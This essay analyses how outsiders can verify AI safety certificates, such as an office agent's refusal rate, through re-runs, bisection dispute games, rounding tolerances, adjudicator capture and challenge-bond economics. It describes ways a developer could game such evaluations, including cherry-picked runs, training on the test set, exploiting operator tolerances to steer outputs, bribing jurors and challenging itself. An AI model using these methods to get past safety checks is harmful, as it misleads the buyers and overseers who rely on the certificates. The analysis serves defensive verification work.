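This test is also too expensive for most outsiders. Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and the scores come from semi-private games, so an outsider would have to use the public ones. A single run may also be inconclusive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about four points between repeated runs of one harness on ARC-AGI-3. Running every evaluation in that study ten times would have added about $145,000 to its cost.

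### How many runs are enough

A re-run of the office agent costs only $200, so a stranger can afford several. The certificate implies a refusal rate of at least 97%, and the true rate is 95%. Suppose the stranger accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest company whose agent refuses exactly 97%, and wants a 90% chance (called the *power* of the test) of catching this one. The number of answers needed is about

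n = [(1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03) + 1.282 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.97 − 0.95)]² ≈ 784.

The square roots measure how much chance scatters the results at each rate. The factors 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a bell curve that cut off the top 5% and 10%. Two runs cost $400 and give 1,000 answers, which is more than enough.

A stranger who stops after one run and disputes the certificate at 478 refusals or fewer will catch the agent about 76% of the time. One who does two runs and disputes it at 960 refusals or fewer out of 1,000 will catch the agent about 94% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest company about 4% of the time.

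The calculation compares the stranger's result with a fixed claim of 97%. Comparing it with the company's single published run would take more answers, because chance affects that run too. Each side would need about 1,640 answers under the two-sample formula implemented in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test scores. The percentages here come from the binomial distribution because bell-curve formulas become unreliable at a few hundred test items or fewer, according to earlier work summarized in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026).

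Strangers who re-run the test can also get misleading results by chance. If 20 of them each apply the two-run rule to an honestly certified agent that refuses exactly 97%, the chance that at least one falsely accuses the company is more than half. An accuser could also run the test 20 times and publish only the worst result. Pooling everyone's runs solves the first problem. The second requires accusers, like developers, to publish every run.

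### Why repeats are not fresh samples

These figures are based on the assumption that all 1,000 answers are independent, but both runs use the same 500 requests. If the agent always fails the same 25 requests and refuses the rest, the second run will match the first exactly, and the stranger will have spent $200 without learning anything new.

*GYROval* (2026) quotes the researcher Miller's warning that several answers to one question are not independent, and *evalci* adds that treating them as independent understates the margin of error. The standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers to each question and ρ measures how strongly those answers agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With two runs (m = 2) and ρ = 0.5, 1,000 answers count as about 667 independent ones, fewer than the 784 needed. With ρ = 1, they count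 as 500.

Whether a re-run needs new requests depends on what is being certified. If the claim is only that the agent refused 485 of a particular 500 harmful requests, repeating them will easily expose an agent that always fails the same 25, because it will refuse only 475 each time. But buyers want to know how often the agent will refuse harmful requests from their own employees. Repeating the same 500 can't bring the margin of error on that rate below about two percentage points either way, so anyone checking it needs new requests.

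New requests are also the only way to expose an agent that the company trained on the test, because that agent will pass every re-run of the old requests.

### Cheating within the tolerance

Any rule that protects honest companies from bad luck also protects companies that are slightly dishonest. Suppose a company repeats its test until it gets a pass, and a stranger then applies the two-run rule:

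| True refusal rate | Average cost of getting a pass | Chance that two re-runs expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $10,000 | 94% |
| 96% | $1,300 | 52% |
| 96.5% | $600 | 22% |
| 97% (honest) | $350 | 4%, a false alarm |

A company with a 95% agent would therefore be better off improving it to 96% and cheating only for the last point. Forgery then costs about an eighth as much, and the two-run check catches it only about half the time. The stranger can respond by doing ten runs, for $2,000, which would expose the 96% agent about 98% of the time. But telling a 96.5% agent from a 97% one with the original error rates takes nearly 10,700 answers, or 22 runs, and a buyer may not care about half a point.

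A company has more room to overstate its score if it can set the tolerance itself. It might say that scores vary between machines, so everyone should accept a re-run within two points of its own score. Two points is less than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs, but it would let the 95% agent keep a certificate for 97%, because the expected difference is exactly two points. The company should have to measure the variation on its own test and state the tolerance in the certificate before anyone re-runs the test.

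### What happened when an outsider ran published artifacts

In *From Runnable to Verifiable* (August 2026), Chen tried public re-running on a large scale, covering research papers that use language models or agents to reproduce known security flaws. Of 104 papers, 59 had publicly available files meant to let others repeat the work. Two other links worked when Chen first checked them but expired before he could download the files.

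Chen then tried to run the files from 18 papers. Ten worked as published, and one more worked after he installed missing software. The other seven failed, often because the authors hadn't listed the required software or because the work depended on outside services or data. These failures don't suggest dishonesty, but they do prevent a stranger from refuting a result by re-running the test.

One collection in the study has 102 test cases, each with a folder labelled with the catalogue number of a known flaw and a script that should trigger that flaw. In 58 of the cases, the script contained a different catalogue number from the one on the folder. Chen found this by comparing the files before running anything, so the figure counts mismatched labels, not failed re-runs. A mismatch doesn't prove that a script tests the wrong flaw, but some of the scripts did. For example, the folder for CVE-2023-25668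 contained a test for CVE-2023-25676. The equivalent in a safety certificate would be a score published under the name of a test that the company hadn't run.

When Chen ran the cases, he also found that a repeatable result can be wrong. He reached a verdict on 30 cases that showed signs of a flaw by repeating each test on a version of the software in which the flaw had been fixed. In 20 of them, the signs still appeared. One script, which was supposed to show a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, crashed both the original and the repaired version because it passed an empty value that no version could handle. Anyone who re-ran the original test would have got the published result every time. In a separate check, seven of 19 tests reported a flaw when given harmless input.

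A re-run therefore repeats the harness's mistakes along with its score. For the office agent, the equivalent check would be to run the harness on an agent known to comply with harmful requests and see whether the harness reports failures. Chen calls the results exploratory, and they come from one collection of cases and a sample of 18 papers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Refutable and checked

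Public re-running works well against an invented score, a secretly altered harness or a lucky run, because new runs will probably score below the certified figure. Those lower scores refute the claim buyers care about, that the agent refuses 97% of these requests, though they don't prove that the original run never happened.

Public re-running doesn't work if the company keeps the requests secret. If it keeps only the weights secret and offers access to a pinned version instead, strangers have to trust that it is serving the version it promised. If it changes the system prompt every week and doesn't keep the old version available, it can blame any low score on changes to the agent since the certificate. Even if a re-run of the published artifact succeeds, customers who can't inspect the product's files can't tell whether the result applies to the product.

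Re-running can also come too late. Customers may start using the agent on the day the company publishes the certificate, but it may be weeks before anyone outside the company repeats the test. If the agent writes an email in the meantime that tricks someone out of a password, refuting the certificate later helps only future customers.

Once the requests are published, competitors can train on them too, on purpose or by accident, which makes the same 500 requests less useful for every later certificate. The company could commit to the artifact's hash before publishing the requests, but this protects only artifacts that already exist. The raw outputs also show which harmful requests worked and how the agent answered them, so the company may have a good reason to give them only to people it has vetted, but then the test would no longer be fully public.

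The most common problem may be that nobody re-runs the test. A stranger who spends $400 on a re-run and finds the certificate accurate gains almost nothing, while other buyers benefit for free. The company can still advertise that its test is open to everyone and that no one has ever refuted the certificate.

A certificate that has passed a stranger's check can be much more reliable than one that nobody has refuted. Suppose that half of all certificates are forged, for agents with a true refusal rate of 95%, and half are honest, for agents at exactly 97%. Suppose also that strangers apply the two-run rule to one certificate in ten. If a buyer knows only that nobody has refuted a certificate, the chance that it is forged falls from 50% to about 48%. If the buyer knows that a stranger repeated the test twice and the agent passed, the chance falls to about 6%.

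Buyers should therefore ask how many outsiders have repeated the test and what they found. Outsiders also need a reason to do this work, such as payment for finding a false certificate.

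## How a staked challenge is raised and decided

A challenge bond pays part of the developer's money to whoever proves the certificate false, which gives strangers a reason to repeat the test. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer or the challenger is right. Deciding should cost far less than running the test, and neither side should be able to buy the outcome.

### From certificate to verdict

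For the office agent, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The company publishes its certificate with the hashes of the weights, system prompt, test set, harness and log. It deposits a bond with a coordinator, who holds the money and enforces the deadlines.
2. A challenge window opens. If nobody objects before it closes, the certificate becomes final and the company gets its bond back.
3. A challenger obtains the files, re-runs the test and gets a result that contradicts the certificate. The challenger posts a deposit too, which discourages baseless complaints.
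4. The adjudicator questions both sides and decides which one is right. A side that misses a deadline loses.
5. The coordinator takes the loser's deposit. Part of it goes to the winner and, in some designs, part goes to whoever decided the dispute.

A bank or a trade association could act as coordinator, but most existing designs use a smart contract, a program that holds money and runs on a blockchain, which is a ledger copied across many independent computers. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) built a dispute system for neural networks on the Ethereum blockchain, but they say a trusted central coordinator would also work.

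The idea is older than its use on blockchains. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, considers a client with a weak computer who asks several servers to do the same large calculation. If their answers differ, the client questions the servers to find out which are wrong. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would fail if most of them lied.

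Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) added deposits and rewards in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. Every computer in the Ethereum network repeats every calculation, so the network can handle only small ones. In their system, TrueBit, one party does a large calculation, anyone may challenge the result, and the network settles any challenge by checking a small piece of the calculation.

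Optimistic rollups now use this method to process payments. A rollup carries out transactions away from Ethereum and reports only the outcome, which Ethereum accepts unless somebody disputes it. In Arbitrum's system, described in *Overview of BoLD*, a participant puts up a bond on a claim about the outcome, and the claim stands if nobody disputes it within the challenge period. The major rollups allow about seven days, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). The period is that long because an attacker might temporarily block an honest challenger's messages.

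A seven-day challenge window may be too short for a safety certificate. A rollup's watchers can run their checking software continuously, but a stranger would have to notice the certificate, download the weights and run the test, probably more than once. A longer window would make buyers wait longer before relying on the certificate, and anyone who discovered a forgery after it closed still couldn't claim the bond.

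### The bisection game

In the bisection game, the parties repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until one step remains, and the adjudicator re-runs only that step. If the adjudicator repeated the whole test, it would need as much computing power as the parties.

Suppose the company and the challenger have the same 16 answers and the same scoring program, but the company counts 15 refusals and the challenger counts 14. The adjudicator asks both for their running totals:

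| Refusals counted after | Company | Challenger | A disagreement starts within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 8 | 8 | 8 | Answers 9 to 16 |
| Answer 12 | 12 | 11 | Answers 9 to 12 |
| Answer 10 | 10 | 10 | Answers 11 and 12 |
| Answer 11 | 11 | 10 | Answer 11 |

Both sides agree that the total was 10 before answer 11, so at most one of them can be right about the total after it. The adjudicator runs the scoring program on answer 11, without looking at the other 15, and rules against whoever got the new total wrong.

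A calculation with n steps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up to a whole number, so doubling its length adds one round. Sixteen steps take four rounds, 500 take nine, a million take 20 and a billion take 30.

Real systems compare hashes of everything in the program's memory, because two different states could give the same running total. Each side also has to fix its intermediate results before the questioning starts, or it could invent them during the questioning. To do this, it builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing every intermediate result, then hashing those hashes in pairs until a single hash is left. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) gives an example with four steps. The two sides' final hashes differ, so each side reveals the two hashes beneath its own. The hash covering steps one and two matches, but the one covering steps three and four doesn't, so both sides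 reveal their results for those two steps. These differ from step three onwards, so the adjudicator runs step three on the result of step two, which both sides accept.

Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimates that a dispute with 26 halvings, enough to single out one step among about 67 million, costs roughly 1.3 ether at the fees it assumes. The parties can shorten the dispute if the adjudicator can check bigger steps. In an example from *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025), checking that a transaction belongs to a list of 4,096 takes 21 moves per player by bisection, but only one step if the adjudicator can run the whole check at once.

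The parties don't have to record every step in advance either. On Arbitrum, they first commit only to the state after each block of transactions. The Arbitrum Foundation explains that they fill in the states within a block only if the dispute reaches that block.

Arbitrum's earlier protocol made an honest participant face each challenger in turn. In the current one, everyone who backs a claim takes part in the same contest, and Arbitrum's *BoLD* states that a single honest party that bonds on the correct state will always win. Disputes over safety certificates would also need to let anyone join. Otherwise, a friend of the company could raise the first challenge and lose it on purpose, leaving the company with a certificate that appeared to have survived a dispute.

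### Why neural networks strain the game

Bisection works only if honest parties always get identical results. They get identical results when they count refusals, but often not when they run a language model, because of rounding. Two honest parties with different chips may disagree from the first large multiplication onwards. Bisection would lead the adjudicator to that harmless difference, and one of them would lose its deposit because of its chip. For this reason, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues list approximate computing as something optimistic verification can't handle.

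One solution is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewriting the basic operations of neural networks, such as matrix multiplication, which are called *operators*. Its dispute procedure, designed mainly for training, first finds the training step at which the parties' results diverge, then the single operator within that step. Re-running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs. Parties who save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search have to repeat only about 5% of the training during a dispute. For a test run, the parties would first look for the request where their results diverge, then the token and then the operator.

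This slows every run, even if nobody disputes it. Arun and colleagues found that a model with about a billion parameters took 58% longer on one type of GPU and 218% longer on another. An eight-billion-parameter model took 98% longer, which would raise the price of the office agent's run from $200 to about $396. Their software supports only models that run on a single GPU, and it uses 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than those in most deployed models.

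### How TAO allows for rounding

Yao and colleagues let honest results differ within limits. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the network's structure, and a tolerance for every operator. A challenger who repeats the calculation can raise a dispute only if the results differ by more than the tolerance.

The party that ran the model then cuts the network into slices, and the challenger names the first slice whose output differs too much from the challenger's own result. They repeat this within the chosen slice until one operator remains. The networks in the study had 1,000 to 5,000 operators, and disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when the parties made two slices each time. On one model, making 12 or more slices each time reduced the number of rounds from about 11 to about three.

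TAO has two kinds of tolerance. The first comes from the rules of computer arithmetic. If a chip adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ one after another, its sum ŝ can differ from the true sum s by at most

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u ÷ (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. With 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.024% in the worst case, where every rounding error pushes the sum the same way. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, γ shrinks to about 4u√(n − 1), or 0.0015%, and the limit holds with at least 99.93% probability. TAO uses this narrower limit.

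The second kind of tolerance is measured. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far each operator's results differed between GPUs, and tripled the largest differences as a safety margin. For language models, the measured tolerances were still 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

When only one operator remains in dispute, the dispute is automatically decided against any result outside the theoretical limit. If the result is within that limit, a small committee re-runs the operator and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance. The committee gives the right verdict only if most of its members are honest.

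The committee turns out to be necessary. Yao and colleagues simulated a cheat who knew all the tolerances and used the room they left to push a model towards a different answer. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when the researchers made them three times looser. When they relied on the theoretical limit that TAO uses, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. Against the worst-case limit, up to 58.6% succeeded on another model. The measured tolerances triggered no false disputes in tests on 1,000 honest inputs.

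These attacks are probably weak evidence about near-ties. The researchers drew each target answer at random from a fifth of the possible answers, so few targets can have been the model's close second choice. Rounding alone can decide a near-tie, so a company that wanted ten extra refusals would look for near-ties. Yao and colleagues suggest setting a tie-breaking rule in advance.

TAO slowed ordinary use of Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger's extra computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one pass through the network. But one pass yields one token, and an agent may write thousands. Yao and colleagues propose searching for the disputed token first and then for the operator, but their figures don't include the token search. They also ran the models with 32-bit numbers, so a company whose agent uses lower precision would have to measure new tolerances.

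### Sampled verifiers instead of challengers

In TAO's basic procedure, nobody checks a result unless someone challenges it, though TAO can also order random audits. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns verifiers to each job at random. Each verifier reports a verdict along with a few of the model's intermediate numbers, chosen at random. A smart contract compares the numbers, allowing for rounding, and penalizes verifiers whose numbers are wrong, so a lazy verifier can't simply approve everything.

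Verification costs less than running the model because the verifier already has the complete answer. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can read a finished text in a single parallel pass. Wang and colleagues put the cost at about 1% of the original run, but by their formula that figure holds only when the prompt makes up about 1% of the whole text. Checking a 20-token refusal to a 100-token request would cost 83% as much as the original run, so verification would save little on a test made up of short refusals.

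The verifier also has to check that the model was likely to choose the words in the finished text. Otherwise, an employee could type a refusal, run it through the real model and present the genuine intermediate numbers as evidence that the model wrote it.

VeriLLM needs an honest majority among all the verifiers in the network, whereas the bisection game needs only one honest challenger. If a dishonest group dominates one job, a party can ask once for a fresh random sample of verifiers, and Wang and colleagues argue that this single appeal is enough to keep the first group honest. The advantage over an open challenge is that somebody checks the result even if no outsider chooses to.

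### What a challenger can dispute

An adjudicator that is only a program can decide some claims about the office agent but not others:

| Claim | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| The artifact produced this log from this seed | Yes, by bisection |
| The harness scores this log at 485 | Yes, by bisection |
| The agent refuses at least 97% of these 500 requests | Yes, if the rules fix the number of new runs and the cut-off |
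| The agent refuses at least 97% of harmful requests | Only after people have agreed which new requests count |
| The agent is safe | No |

A company that rewrote ten answers in its log would lose a dispute over the first claim. But a company that ran the test 50 times and published the best run would win, because the artifact did produce that log. A company whose harness scores only the first sentence would win a dispute over the second claim if the certificate contains the hash of that harness. A challenge procedure that covers only these two claims may therefore uphold a forged certificate.

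The third claim would expose the lucky run. The rules could require new runs with seeds from a public draw held after the challenge begins. Each new run is then an exact calculation, so if the two sides report different scores, they can settle the difference by bisection.

The cut-off should produce fewer false alarms than the two-run rule's 4%, because the company now stands to lose money. Suppose the rules require ten runs, and the company loses its bond if its agent refuses 4,810 or fewer of the 5,000 requests. If the answers are independent, an agent that refuses 97% of requests would unfairly lose the bond less than one time in a thousand, and the 95% agent would still fail almost every time.

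A human adjudicator has to decide the last claim, because there is no fixed calculation to repeat and people disagree about what "safe" means and how much harm is acceptable. The company could also defend almost any result by saying it had meant something else.

Secret weights prevent a challenge, because a challenger who can't run the artifact has no result to compare with the company's. Yao and colleagues limit TAO to open models and cases where authorized checkers can repeat the run. Using authorized checkers might suit a company that trusts a few vetted testers, but then the company or its regulator decides who may challenge. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies whether two competing parties, one of them honest, could help a weak verifier judge a model that it can only query. It finds that the known methods of refereed delegation don't seem to apply directly to this problem.

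A company could also publish the hash of its weights and then fail to hand them over when challenged. Rollups have a separate challenge for missing data, which requires the accused party to publish it. Weights are many gigabytes, far too large to post on a blockchain, so the coordinator would need some other way to confirm that the challenger received them.

### A registry of verdicts

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025), a draft Ethereum standard, would give AI agents a public place to record checks of their work. Its validation registry lets a developer ask a validator to check a piece of work, for example by repeating it. The request contains a hash of the data the validator needs. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, and the registry stores the answer with the validator's address.

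The registry makes verdicts easy to find and hard to delete, but it doesn't show whether a verdict is right. A later version of the text on Ethereum's site leaves rewards and penalties for validators to other systems. It also warns that the standard can't guarantee an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

Under those rules, only the agent's owner or operator can request a validation, and they name the validator in the request. The office-agent company could create three validators and have each one award 100. The registry would correctly show an average of 100 from three validators. Buyers can filter the results by validator, but they have to know which validators to trust. An outsider who thinks the certificate is false can't request a validation, so the registry would need a separate challenge procedure.

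### When a party captures the adjudicator

Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that their judges always decide correctly. This is reasonable when the judge is a large network repeating one small calculation, but much less safe when people vote.

*Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on the Solana blockchain, uses jurors who stake money. In its example, a client and a software developer disagree over whether the developer delivered work worth 2,000 digital dollars. Three jurors vote, for a total fee of 15 dollars. The jurors whose votes match the final ruling share the fee and part of the penalties. If two jurors match it, each gets seven dollars of the fee. Either side has 72 hours to appeal.

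Jurors are paid for agreeing with the final ruling. An honest juror will usually expect the others to vote for the truth, and will do the same. But if jurors learn that one person controls most of the votes, they earn more by voting with that person, even when the ruling is plainly wrong.

*Accord* treats capture as something with a price. An attacker can acquire a majority of the stake or bribe jurors, and the cheaper of the two sets the limit:

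C* = min(C_stake, C_bribe).

Applications should bring only disputes worth less than C*. The value of a dispute over a safety certificate is easy to underestimate because it includes the certificate as well as the bond. A company that posted a $50,000 bond and holds a certificate worth $1,000,000 would lose both if it lost the dispute, so it would pay up to about $1,050,000 to win.

If all the jurors together have staked $1.5 million, the company can buy a majority of the stake for slightly more than $750,000 and sell it afterwards, though probably for less. Bribery may cost less. If 21 jurors hear the case and each has $5,000 at stake, the company could bribe 11 of them for around $55,000 by promising each slightly more than $5,000. Unless an appeal overturns the ruling, the bribed jurors also keep their stakes, because they voted with the majority.

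Allowing appeals to a larger jury makes bribery more expensive, and so does drawing the jurors in secret. Giving jurors a narrower question probably helps more. TAO's committee could also take bribes, but it votes on one operator with known inputs and a published tolerance, so anyone with a suitable chip can repeat the calculation and expose a wrong ruling. If a bribed jury rules that the office agent is safe, outsiders have no calculation to repeat and may never be able to tell the bribe from an honest difference of opinion.

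## Whether a bond deters forgery

Even if the adjudicator always rules correctly, the company loses its bond only when someone challenges the certificate. How well a bond deters forgery therefore depends on how likely a challenge is, which depends on what challengers can expect to earn.

### How large the bond has to be

Let G be the company's gain from a forged certificate, B its bond and q the probability that a challenger exposes the forgery. The company keeps G with probability 1 − q and loses B with probability q. Forging therefore loses money on average if qB > (1 − q)G, which means

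B > G(1 − q) ÷ q.

In the example G is $1,000,000, ignoring the $10,000 or so that the repeated runs cost.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Bond needed if exposure wipes out the gain | Bond needed if the company keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 90% | $111,000 | $1,111,000 |

The middle column applies if the challenger wins before the company has sold anything under the certificate. If the company sells for months first and keeps the revenue, the bond has to exceed G ÷ q. When q is 90%, that is ten times the amount in the middle column, so even very good checkers need to work quickly.

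*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) derives the first condition as the checking rate that a given bond requires: q > G ÷ (G + B).

### When checking pays

A challenger who checks a certificate spends c and wins a reward R if the certificate is false. If f is the share of false certificates, checking pays only if fR > c.

In Landis's model, a successful challenger receives half of the bond and the other half is destroyed ("burned"). If the bond is $1,000,000 and a check costs $2,000, the price of ten runs, checking is profitable on average only if more than 0.4% of certificates are false ($2,000 ÷ $500,000).

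Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, put the two conditions together. If challengers check everything, no company forges. If no company forges, challengers stop checking, and then forging pays again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so the only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options:

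q = G ÷ (G + B) and f = c ÷ R.

In the example, challengers expose half of all forgeries, and 0.4% of certificates are false. About one certificate in 500 is false and survives.

Mamageishvili and Felten also count what the checker would lose if a false claim were accepted. If a customer stands to lose $500,000 by relying on a bad agent, checking is worth twice as much to that customer as to a stranger, and the forging rate falls to 0.2%. Large customers may therefore make better challengers than bounty hunters. The researchers expect real systems to do better than their model because some people check out of altruism or to protect their reputation.

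### The verifier's dilemma

The equilibrium requires some forgery, because without it a challenger would spend $2,000 on every check and never win anything. Researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*, and it is still a problem. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *One Node, Two Roles* that verifiers earn nothing as long as every claim is correct.

A bigger bond doesn't solve the problem, and it can make matters worse:

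| Bond | Reward | Forgeries exposed | False certificates | False certificates that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.20% |
| $9,000,000 | $500,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.36% |
| $9,000,000 | $4,500,000 | 10% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

With a $9,000,000 bond, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to make the company indifferent between forging and not forging, so challengers check less. If the reward stays at $500,000, companies forge as often as before and are caught less often. The bigger bond reduces forgery only if the reward also grows.

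Cheaper checking also deters forgery. If a challenger needed only two runs, costing $400, the forging rate would fall below 0.1%. A company that publishes well-organized files makes checking cheaper, which makes everyone's certificates more reliable without any change to the bond.

### An argument that omits the forger's gain

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, subtitled *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty*, propose bonds for almost any task that one AI agent does for another. One of their applications is close to a safety certificate: somebody stakes money on the claim that a model rejects prohibited content, and challengers profit by showing that it doesn't. They argue that truth is the only rational outcome if

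B > F ÷ Pₑ,

where F is the cost of proving an error and Pₑ is the estimated probability that an error exists.

This is the challenger's condition, with the whole bond as the reward. With F at $2,000 and Pₑ at 0.4%, the bond has to exceed $500,000. Shi and Joo then use the same Pₑ as the probability that a challenger catches a cheat. A cheat who posts a $600,000 bond therefore has an expected loss of $2,400. Shi and Joo conclude that cheating is irrational because this loss exceeds the $2,000 cost of a challenge. But a forger would compare the $2,400 with a gain of $1,000,000. At a 0.4% chance of exposure, it would take a bond of $249,000,000 to deter this company.

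If profitable checking attracted enough challengers to make exposure nearly certain, forgery would become rare and checking would stop being profitable. Shi and Joo partly concede this. They say that challengers may think errors in obscure tasks are too unlikely to be worth looking for, and suggest subsidizing people to investigate regardless of profit.

Shi and Joo also assume that whenever a result is wrong, at least one participant can detect the error and prove it at finite cost. This assumption holds for the office agent if the company publishes everything. It fails if the company keeps the weights secret or if the claim is that the agent is "safe". Shi and Joo accept this limit and would admit only tasks whose errors people can feasibly prove.

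### Free-riding among challengers

Each challenger would rather let someone else pay for the check. Mamageishvili and Felten analyzed the case where several challengers split the reward for finding the same false claim. The chance that at least one of them checks doesn't change, because it depends only on G and B, but each one checks less often and forgery rises.

With ten challengers for the office agent, each would check about 6.7% of certificates. Together they would still expose half of the forgeries, but the forging rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.54%. The increase is much larger when a forger has more to gain. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example of a rollup holding $1 billion, with a deposit of $1 million and a checking cost of $1, a single checker would check 99.9% of claims. With twelve checkers, each would check about 44%, and false claims would be nearly six times as common. Mamageishvili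 and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case a few go offline.

Free-riding looks mild for the office agent in this calculation, but the result depends on challengers correctly guessing how often the others check. If each of the ten expects the other nine to do enough checking, none of them will check.

### A developer that challenges itself

*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a way for a forger to lose less money. In Lee's model, a proposer deposits D, and whoever first wins a dispute against the proposer receives a share α of D plus the stake the proposer posted for the dispute. Lee says most real rollups promise the winner nearly all of D.

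Suppose a stranger correctly challenges the office-agent company's certificate. The company files a second challenge through an account it secretly controls and makes sure this dispute finishes first. Its own account collects the reward, which is a share α of the bond D, so the company loses only (1 − α)D. If α is 1, it loses nothing. The stranger has spent $2,000 on the challenge and gets nothing.

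Even without such an account, the company can sell the right to finish first. Lee proposes a contract that auctions this right, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. Because the reward is worth about the same to everyone, competition pushes the bids up to almost its full value. If n bidders value it at amounts spread evenly over a range μ, the company's expected loss is

(1 − α)D + 2μ ÷ (n + 1).

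With a $1,000,000 bond paid out in full, nine bidders and a range of $20,000, the company loses about $4,000. More challengers and higher rewards make its loss smaller, which is the opposite of what the scheme's designers wanted.

Lee probably overestimates how many people would bid. He compares the cost of taking part with the winner's expected profit, which is $2,000 here, but each bidder has only a one-in-nine chance of winning. A bidder's expected profit is therefore about $222, and bidders would stay away if taking part cost more than that. The version with a secret account doesn't have this weakness.

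Lee suggests two repairs. The coordinator could hold the reward until every dispute over the certificate has ended, or challengers could submit a hash of their decision first and reveal the decision later, so that the company can't copy them. Neither fully works against a company that forged its certificate, because it knows the certificate is false before anyone else does and can submit its own challenge in the first minute.

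Burning part of the bond works better, because no secret account can recover burned money. But it also reduces the reward, and with it the incentive to check:

| Share of a $1,000,000 bond paid to the challenger | Reward | Company's loss if it challenges itself | Share of false certificates at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.2% |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
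| 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 | 2% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990,000 | 20% |

If a company can challenge its own certificate and collect the reward, only the burned part of the bond deters forgery. When half the bond is burned, challengers would have to expose 67% of forgeries to make forging unprofitable, rather than the 50% that would be enough if the company lost the whole bond.

Arbitrum is close to the bottom row. Its *BoLD FAQ* says that defenders who put up money in a dispute are guaranteed only 1% of the forfeited bonds, because an attacker could place the honest bonds itself. The rest goes to a treasury whose members may decide to pay the defenders more. So small a bounty is probably enough because checking is cheap, with the heaviest stage of a dispute taking about $2.50 of computing, and because many of the people checking have their own money on the chain.

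Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether any rule can both protect honest challengers from losses and guarantee that a cheat loses a set share of its deposit. They found that paying only one winning challenger fails if the cheat or an outside auctioneer sells priority. If a fair lottery picks the winner, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers. Paying every valid challenger an equal share can work if the scheme also destroys part of the deposit.

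For example, suppose 20 challengers each spend $2,000, the company secretly controls eight of them, and it must lose at least 80% of a $1,000,000 bond. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the scheme can pay the challengers between 4% and 50% of the bond. At 50%, each challenger gets $25,000, and the company recovers $200,000 through the eight it controls.

However, Lee and colleagues' guarantee that challengers will break even applies only when the certificate is false, which challengers can't know until they have paid to check it. If all 20 challengers checked every certificate and each received $25,000 when one was false, 8% of certificates would have to be false for them to break even. Lee and colleagues also assume that the cheat controls fewer than half of the challengers, but a company that can open accounts freely may control far more.

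### Nuisance challenges

A rival could file a baseless challenge just to delay the certificate, so a challenger's deposit should at least equal the cost of the delay. Arbitrum used the cost of delay to set its own bonds in October 2024. Users had about $3.4 billion in Arbitrum One, its main chain, and at 5% annual interest, waiting an extra week for all of it would have cost them about $3.27 million.

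If the office agent's certificate brings in its $1,000,000 evenly over a year, a week's delay costs the company about $19,000. A challenger with sound evidence could risk a deposit of that size, since an honest agent fails less than one time in a thousand under the ten-run rule. But a rival that expects to win a large contract during the delay might be willing to forfeit $19,000.

A rich party can also win by outlasting a poor one. In the conference talk *Fraud proofs war*, Donno (2024) calls this an exhaustion attack and argues that it undermines the promise that one honest challenger is enough. Arbitrum set its bonds so that attackers must spend about $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend. It considered a ratio of 1,000 to one, but a challenger would have needed a million ether, worth $2.56 billion at the time. The company is usually the richer side in a dispute over a certificate,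 so the rules should make it expensive for the company to contest every step.

### Bonds that small developers can't afford

If strangers expose only one forgery in ten, the company needs a $9,000,000 bond, and a startup selling its first agent is unlikely to have that. At 4% interest, locking up the money costs about $7,000 for a week and $360,000 for a year. A longer challenge window gives strangers more time to run the test, but it also costs more, which is hardest on small developers.

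An honest company also risks losing its bond to a wrong verdict. If the chance of a wrong verdict is one in a thousand, each challenge to a $9,000,000 bond costs the company $9,000 on average.

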